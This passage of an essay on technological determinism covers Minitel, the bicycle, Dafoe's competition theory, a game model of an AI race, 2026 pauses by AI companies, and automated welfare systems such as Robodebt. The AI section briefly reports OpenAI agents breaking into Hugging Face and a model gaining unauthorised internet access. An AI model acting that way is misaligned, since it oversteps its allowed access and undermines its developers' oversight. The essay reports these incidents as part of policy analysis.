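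The design reflected that expectation. A terminal received data at 1,200 bits per second but sent it at only 75, since someone consulting a directory reads far more than she types. At about ten bits per character, the sending rate allowed seven or eight characters a second. Most people can't type that fast, so the designers had accidentally made the terminal fast enough for typed conversation.

Users of Gretel, an early service in Strasbourg, discovered that they could message one another through a function the operators used to help people who got stuck. The operators then offered messaging as a service, and others copied them. Strangers chatted under false names, often about sex. In 1985 there was so much traffic that the national data network broke down, which also cut off banks and government offices.

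In Feenberg's terms, users changed the secondary level while the circuits stayed the same. They turned a machine for getting information into one for meeting people, and the industry then built its services around that use. The case also complicates Habermas's distinction between work and interaction, since people used the same terminal for both.

But the billing system helped the users. From 1984 the telephone authority charged for many services by the minute and shared the income with the companies that provided them, so a long flirtation brought in more money than a quick search for a telephone number. Users got their way on a point where the operators profited from giving in. The users never controlled the network, and when France Télécom closed it in 2012, those who still liked their terminals couldn't keep it going.

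### Which bicycle was the efficient one?

Better-known evidence comes from a 1984 study of the early bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. They belonged to a movement called the social construction of technology, which explains why a design succeeded by studying the people who argued over it.

In the 1870s the fashionable bicycle had pedals fixed directly to a huge front wheel. A bigger wheel meant more speed because it went farther with each turn of the pedals, about 14 feet for a wheel 54 inches across. But the rider sat high and almost over the axle, so a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars. Young men who wanted to show off liked the danger, but older men did not, and women also had to contend with long skirts and public disapproval.

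Pinch and Bijker say the high-wheeled bicycle had *interpretative flexibility*, meaning that one group could think it excellent while another thought it bad. Inventors tried many alternatives, including tricycles. By the 1880s a chain could drive the rear wheel, and with two-to-one gearing a 28-inch wheel went further per turn of the pedals than the old 54-inch one. Racers had yet to accept the low "safety" bicycle.

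John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, thought it ridiculous until riders using it started to win. They then accepted it as a way of going faster. Pinch and Bijker call this *closure*, the point at which groups stop disagreeing about a design because each regards its own problem as solved.

The study is good evidence against Ellul's claim that measurement automatically determines the winner, since for years the groups disagreed about what to measure. But it damages his claim less than it first appears, because by the 1890s the choice of measure no longer mattered. The safety bicycle with air tyres was by then faster, safer and more comfortable than the high-wheeler, which it replaced within a few years. The cycling historian Nick Clayton also disputed the history, arguing in 2002 that Pinch and Bijker had used unreliable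 older books and got important facts wrong.

### People who never had a say

Winner attacked this approach in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993). He agreed that technologies could have turned out differently, but objected that the sociologists identified the "relevant social groups" by looking at who had taken part in the argument. People whom nobody consulted leave few traces in it, and powerful groups keep some issues off the agenda.

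For example, researchers studying the design of the tomato harvester would interview engineers, large growers and canning companies. They could easily miss the pickers, who had no part in the design, even though Winner had earlier cited an estimate that mechanisation eliminated about 32,000 jobs.

He also objected that constructivists explained why a device took its form but said little about what it then did to people, and offered no standard for judging the result. Feenberg partly agrees. He thinks constructivists did a great service by showing that many groups influence design, but can't easily explain why some groups have so much more influence than others.

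Sociologists can reply that they can add the missing groups. In 1996 Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline studied American farmers who jacked up their Model T Fords and used the engines to run washing machines and corn shellers. This extended the method to users who had taken no part in the original design. But the farmers could adapt their cars because they owned them, and benefit claimants have no such control over the benefit office's software.

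### Chosen, but hard to change

The boiler, the bicycle and Minitel refute the strict form of technological autonomy, which holds that people do not effectively steer technology at all. In each case an identifiable group wanted something different and got it. But writers chose these successes to show that change is possible, so we can't use them to estimate how often people try and fail.

They don't rule out a weaker claim, that people may choose a design freely and later find they can't get rid of it. Marcuse already made both points in *One-Dimensional Man*. He describes the technological society as one "project" among several that people could have pursued, but says that once it is at work in the basic institutions, it "tends to become exclusive". The reasons can be as ordinary as the cost of replacing equipment that everything else depends on.

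This problem is worse because, as both Winner and Feenberg observe, the public nearly always intervenes after a technology is in use. By then, owners have already bought the equipment. Decades passed between the first boiler explosions and the law of 1852, and in Flint officials dismissed residents' complaints for more than a year.

A company's control over a model can stand in the way of an alternative design even when cost does not. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the old model's warmer manner and protested, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to it again. A model's manner now clearly mattered as well as its test scores, and Feenberg could fairly count that as a change in the technical code. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company could have kept running the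 model but decided not to, and the users who wanted to keep it had no copy of their own.

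## Competition as the force behind adoption

OpenAI could withdraw a model its users were fond of, but it would have been much harder to stop building new ones while its rivals continued. Such competition supports a version of technological autonomy in which technology needs no will of its own. People who reject an advantageous technology lose money, territory or influence to people who adopt it. After enough rounds, most remaining competitors are adopters, even though they may all dislike the result.

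### Dafoe's account of determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out this version in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but Dafoe wanted to recover the defensible claims behind it. He treats determinism as a family of claims that emphasise technology's independence from human intentions, its power to shape society, or both.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right if they look at different scales. Pinch and Bijker followed a few groups of cyclists over a couple of decades and found that people had plenty of choice. A historian who compares whole states over two centuries will find less variety, because nearly every state with a serious army has equipped it in much the same way.

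Dafoe explains the difference through *military-economic adaptationism*. Rulers and managers try many arrangements, but rivals with stronger armies or economies defeat or bankrupt those whose arrangements leave them weak, and others copy the winners out of fear. Competition therefore limits the paths that technology and society can take together. Dafoe presents this as a special case of *sociotechnical selectionism*, a broader theory in which some arrangements spread at the expense of others for whatever reason. If taste or politics decides what spreads, the broader theory leads to a mild form of the constructivists' conclusion.

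Japan illustrates how much the adoption of a technology depends on rivals. In the seventeenth century its shoguns restricted gun-making, and for about two hundred years Japanese gunsmiths did little to improve their weapons, though historians dispute how far the country gave up firearms. The shoguns had ended a long civil war, and no foreign power was about to invade. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the end of the century Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

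The military historian Alex Roland rejects technological determinism, even for weapons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios for gradual AI catastrophe, takes up his metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Deciding against a weapon is harder for a general whose enemy has already adopted it.

States sometimes decline a weapon that an enemy has. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. This did not put the United States at a disadvantage, because it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. So Dafoe's mechanism applies only to technologies that give a real advantage, and governments have to guess which those are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts AI among them, arguing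 that a nation's strength will depend on adopting it quickly and prudently. It also warns that commanders may end up reflexively clicking "accept", in which case an army would have gained speed but lost some control over the fighting.

### Two developers and one changed payoff

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to slow down for safety work or speed up. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including public safety. The same values apply to the other developer.

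| | Rival slows down | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 6 | 1 |
| Developer speeds up | 8 | 3 |

If the rival slows down, the developer gets 8 by speeding up and 6 by slowing down. If the rival speeds up, the developer gets 3 by speeding up and 1 by slowing down. Speeding up is better in both cases, so both developers do it and get 3 each. They can foresee this result, and both would prefer the 6 they could have had by slowing down together, but neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

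The payoff of 8 is for a developer that breaks a promise to slow down and stays ahead for a good while. Suppose outside inspectors work in both companies and report a breach within weeks. The rival then speeds up too, so the lead is short and worth only 5. If a developer expects its rival to slow down, it now does better by slowing down too (6 instead of 5). Once both have slowed down, neither has a reason to change.

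Unfortunately, speeding up together is also stable, since a developer who slows down alone gets 1 instead of 3. Each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow down. If that probability is *p*, slowing down is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 5*p*. Speeding up is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

Mutual restraint is harder with more rivals. Suppose one rival that doesn't slow down is enough to spoil the result, and each of four rivals independently slows down with probability 0.9. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66, which is just short of what is needed.

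Liability can do more than inspection to slow the race. If a developer that speeds up expects to pay 3 in damages whatever the other does, speeding up is worth 5 against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one, and slowing down is better in both cases. Fear of an accident may do less. If an accident becomes likely only when both race, so that racing together is worth 0 instead of 3, slowing down becomes the best response to a fast rival, but speeding up is still the best response to a slow one, so each developer would prefer that the other slow down.

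### Technology or capital

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with starting the modern debate about determinism by remarking that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The remark is doubtful as history, since the abbot of St Albans confiscated hand-mills to protect his feudal income. Marx also offered, in *Capital* (1867), a rival to the idea that technology is what has become an end in itself.

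Most people sell something to buy something they need. A capitalist starts with money, buys materials and labour, and sells the product for more money, which he reinvests. This process has no natural stopping point, because any sum can be made larger. On Marx's account, the growth of capital is the true end in itself, and technology is one means to it.

Competition pushes capitalists to keep adopting new machines. Suppose every mill owner makes cloth for £8 a yard and sells it for £10. One of them buys a loom that cuts the cost to £6, and his profit doubles from £2 to £4 a yard. As others buy the same loom, the price falls to £8. Owners with the new loom are then back to a profit of £2 a yard, and those who still use old looms make nothing.

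Dafoe would predict the same thing about the looms. The two explanations differ over what the mill owners would do if a worse loom were more profitable. In the 1920s the world's leading light bulb makers formed a cartel, later known as Phoebus, which set the life of a bulb at 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer. Their engineers could make longer-lasting bulbs, though these were somewhat dimmer. This case suggests that companies will hold a technology back when doing so is profitable and no rival can take advantage.

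The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is evidence for Dafoe's claim that competition drives the adoption of technology. The Soviet government had no shareholders, yet it spent enormous sums to match American nuclear weapons. A Marxist can explain the American buildup by the profits of arms manufacturers, but Soviet planners were responding to a military threat.

If bigger AI models stopped being profitable, what happened next would help show whether capital or rivalry between states drives their development. If it is capital, investors should move their money elsewhere and the training of such models should stop. If governments paid for the training instead because they feared one another, rivalry would be the better explanation. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is closer to Marx when he writes that the arc of any emerging technology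 "bends toward money". But he draws a hopeful conclusion, because regulation can change what is profitable.

### Momentum and lock-in

Even a developer with no rivals may find it hard to change course. The historian Thomas Hughes studied an example from the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia by combining gases under very high pressure. After the war it looked for other uses for its high-pressure equipment and the engineers who worked with it, and made methanol, then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s BASF was part of the combine IG Farben, and its synthetic petrol cost far more than imported fuel. In December 1933 Hitler's government agreed to guarantee the company a price for the petrol. Hughes argued that the earlier investment had helped to push IG Farben towards the regime.

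Hughes called this effect *technological momentum*. People can steer a system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, more of them have jobs, skills and money invested in keeping it as it is, so he thought that social choice explains more of a system's development at the beginning and technology explains more later.

Lock-in can happen even when the established design is worse. Suppose a software tool is worth its own quality plus 0.1 for every other user, because users share code and advice. Tool A has a quality of 10 and 100 users, so it is worth 20 to a newcomer. Tool B has a quality of 15 and no users, so it is worth 15. The newcomer sensibly picks A, even though B would be worth 25 if all 100 users moved to it.

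*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) applies this reasoning to AI, where chance events early on may have favoured some designs over others. It cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even though everyone would benefit if some kept developing the alternatives. A treaty ending the race between AI companies would not remove these incentives or the data centres the companies had already built.

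### Pauses and policy changes in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits Dafoe's theory well. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to accept a payoff of 1 if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

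By August, however, companies were slowing down without waiting for one another. OpenAI reported in "Path to Astra" that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

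Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any pledge to slow down, which corresponds to the change from 8 to 5 in the game.

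Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back what they released, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Companies that only held back releases would still be competing privately on research.

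OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after 20 September, when one of them gained limited internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters.

### Whether the pauses held

The second training pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, Asianet Newsable reports in *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had patched the weaknesses it found. Its models now practise on an offline copy of the web, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. In a pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times'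 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so shelving version 6.1 did not delay its successor for long. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

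On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, though smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

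The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

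Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the theory, since a company can wait longer without falling behind if its rivals have to wait too.

Rivals followed mainly with statements. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. According to a longer version of the UA.News article, they did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit. Both companies had promised embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.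 Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, points out that the United States had no new law on the subject by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Companies find it hard to slow down partly because agreeing to do so together may break antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation would avoid this problem, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

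These events refute the claim that no developer can hold back for even a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes his theory as saying that everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a time, but competition constrains the result on a larger scale. If a company delayed for longer than its lead over its rivals, or a rival matched its delay, that would be stronger evidence against the theory.

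Still, the penalty for caution may be lower than the 1 in the table. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Yet in September Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race. This example applies more to a leader than to a company in fourth place, which has no lead to lose.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race for speed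 as well as a race for safety.

The delay doesn't settle the dispute between Dafoe and Marx either. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slower progress would help the companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last and investors could more easily see how they would make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. If Albergotti is right, there were both safety and financial reasons for the delay. The chip maker Nvidia profits from every new data centre, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the case for slowing down.

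### When people say that nobody can stop it

In the first version of the game, a developer's beliefs about its rival make no difference, because speeding up is best whatever the rival does. In the version with inspectors, the outcome depends on those beliefs. A developer that hears "somebody will build it anyway" often enough may lower its estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.5. It then speeds up, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. Claims that a technology is inevitable can therefore help make it so, but only where people would hold back if they trusted others to hold back too.

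Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development. An official in either country who takes these statements at face value has good reason to expect the other side to keep developing AI.

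The belief also affects whether anyone tries to pass a law. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable, and connects this view to the Silicon Valley ideal of "permissionless innovation", in which companies try things without first asking for approval. By November 2026 some people working on AI safety had concluded that it was too late for policy. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this conclusion defeatist and premature. That same week California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. Such proposals are less likely to pass if their natural supporters have stopped working on them.

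Amodei rejects fatalism because he thinks the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do. But he also calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends on what others will do, which better verification might change. But verification will not help if developers think a pause is undesirable in itself and would rather race than stop together. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.

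A mistaken belief that a race is under way can also start one. American and British scientists worked on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942, the German army had given up on getting a bomb in time for the war. When it became clear in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and from then on the Americans did have a rival.

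## Automated decisions in public administration

Competition may push companies to adopt a technology they do not want, but a welfare department has no competitors. The Australian government automated the recovery of welfare debts in 2015 because ministers wanted budget savings. Government lawyers had warned before the launch that the method might be unlawful, but the government continued to use it for more than four years.

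A calculation usually gains authority over people in small steps. An office takes data collected for another purpose and runs it through a rule or a model. The result is at best a reason to look at a person's file, but staff begin to treat it as a finding. The office then asks the person to disprove it. If she doesn't reply or can't find the evidence, the finding stands, and it may remain in force while she appeals. Australia's Robodebt scheme went through all of these steps.

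### How an average became a debt

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight fell as they earned more. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures to find people who might have under-reported. According to the Royal Commission into Robodebt, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a compliance officer then checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

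Robodebt removed most of that work. The department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Unless a recipient supplied other evidence, software spread their pay evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. If the fortnightly average was too high for the benefit they had received, the software calculated an overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and has no work in the other 13. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, so the software assigns her A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. (These are round figures, not the actual rates.)

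| Each fortnight | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit due by law | Benefit due on the average | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work (13) | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$125 | A$425 |
| In work (13) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$125 | None |

She reported everything correctly and received only what the law allowed, but she now seems to owe 13 times A$425, or A$5,525. The department's 10 per cent penalty brings that to A$6,077.50. By the same averages, the department underpaid her by A$125 in each fortnight she worked. Even if it credited her for that, she would still seem to owe A$3,900 before the penalty.

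If the data had shown that she worked only from July to December, the software would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and found no discrepancy. But employers did not have to report anything more precise than the financial year. ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an expert report by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who said that experts had long known that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings.

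Before automation, officials rarely used averages, and usually had the recipient's agreement when they did, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report in the legal magazine LSJ. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) similarly observes that the calculation stayed the same under automation, but the quality of the information that went into it changed because no officer had investigated the case first.

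The department also made its result hard to dispute. It left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some of those who responded confirmed that the annual figure was right, without being warned that the department would average it and bill them. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

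Robodebt did not involve machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, because benefits legally depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing. By early March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would keep assessing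 income in the same way. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, noted that legalising the scheme would have meant retrospectively changing the rules under which people had received benefits. She thought Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted this. The software made the change without a vote, which is close to what Winner meant when he called technology a form of legislation.

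In September 2016 the department moved from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January newspapers were carrying many stories about people with false debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The department paused the online system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, was already examining whether the scheme was lawful. Officials first gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the department had since changed its process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

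The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people of corruption, including Morrison. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, a finding he rejected. The two findings are compatible because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

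People could appeal, and some won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled in a number of cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those people's records but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other claimants could not cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but nobody asked for a final version.

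In 2019 two women took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and was told in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way. Shortly afterwards it settled the second case and accepted a court declaration against it.

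In 2015 the Australian government expected a package of measures that included the Robodebt scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and later agreed to refund that money. A first class-action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. Claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or didn't care, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About A$475 million of that is compensation, and relatives who became mentally ill after a death connected to a debt can claim part of it. The two settlements come to about A$660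 million.

### A learned model in the Dutch tax office

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a machine-learning model from April 2013 to July 2020 to identify applications for childcare allowance that were likely to contain errors. The model itself determined which signals mattered. It gave high risk scores to people on low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*.

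Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that this system, which it calls a risk classification model, reproduced officials' assumptions about foreigners, so that people without Dutch nationality came under suspicion more often. A model that learns from past checks can make such an assumption look like evidence. Suppose officials check 500 of 1,000 applications from one group and 100 of 1,000 from another, and 10 per cent of the applications in each group contain errors. They find 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, the first group seems five times as error-prone, and the model will send officials still more applications from that group.

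Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that an official had to review each flagged application but was not told why its score was high. The Dutch privacy regulator also criticised the tax authority's data. The authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million.

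The model selected families for investigation, but the size of their debts resulted from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the full €10,000. An innocent administrative mistake could start a fraud investigation, according to the parliamentary report that AP covered in December 2020. Some families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, not because the model had selected them.

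The courts applied the same rule to parents who challenged the decisions. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, enforced it strictly for years and did not begin to ask whether the repayments were proportionate until 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The head of its judicial division later told a parliamentary committee that the tax authority had always assured the court it would arrange affordable repayments (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). But the authority had ignored its guidelines on what parents could afford. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

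Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that between 2,000 and 3,000 children of affected parents were removed from their homes. A special committee spoke with 35 children and 61 parents and concluded that none of those children would have gone into care if somebody had dealt with the false accusations earlier. These families had volunteered to speak, so their accounts can't show how many of the other removals the debts caused.

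### Three systems without machine learning

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and could generate a fraud accusation without an official reviewing the case. Claimants told a federal court that it spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings over fortnights. The agency sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. It could then demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seize wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

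The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015, when it stopped deciding cases by computer alone. It found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. Human involvement appears to have reduced errors, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and a 44 per cent error rate in fraud findings is still a serious problem. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

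In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software that recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the till contained less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally required the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, to make up the difference. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall and watched it double as she followed the instructions. She could not reopen the next day without signing a declaration that the accounts balanced, so she signed it. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

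Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these prosecutions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. But the records of software faults belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, and sub-postmasters did not know what to ask for. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

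England's 2020 exam grades came from a statistical formula. The pandemic had closed the schools, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, thought the estimates too generous, so in larger classes it used only the ranking and assigned grades based on the school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams. If a tenth of a school's maths pupils had recently earned the top grade, roughly the two highest-ranked pupils in a class of twenty would get it. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had earned it would probably miss out. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools.

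On 13 August, pupils learned that 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Many lost their university places, and pupils protested outside the education ministry. Ofqual published rules for appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August it abandoned the formula and let pupils keep their teachers' estimates if these were higher.

### Albania's virtual minister

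In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, went further than any of these governments by announcing that a computer system called Diella would be a minister. Diella runs on a large language model, a form of machine learning, and had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them "100% incorruptible".

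Diella is not legally a minister. The presidential decree appointing the Cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to the German broadcaster DW. Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Because Diella has no legal existence, it can't sign a contract, and a human office-holder has to award a tender whatever Diella recommends.

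That may leave a company that loses a tender worse off. If an official signs whatever the software suggests, the company can sue the official's department but may never learn what the suggestion was based on. The opposition asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for the system's decisions, according to Channels TV. In the same article, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia said that assuming a machine has no biases implies that people must submit to it.

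Diella has since attracted attention mainly for the lawsuits over it. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the Council of Ministers in the administrative court. She says she never agreed to become a minister. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. If those suspicions prove right, an incorruptible minister would be of limited use, because a corrupt official could change its instructions.

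### Who could object, and how long it took

| System | Who set the objective | Who acted on the output | Who could contest it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
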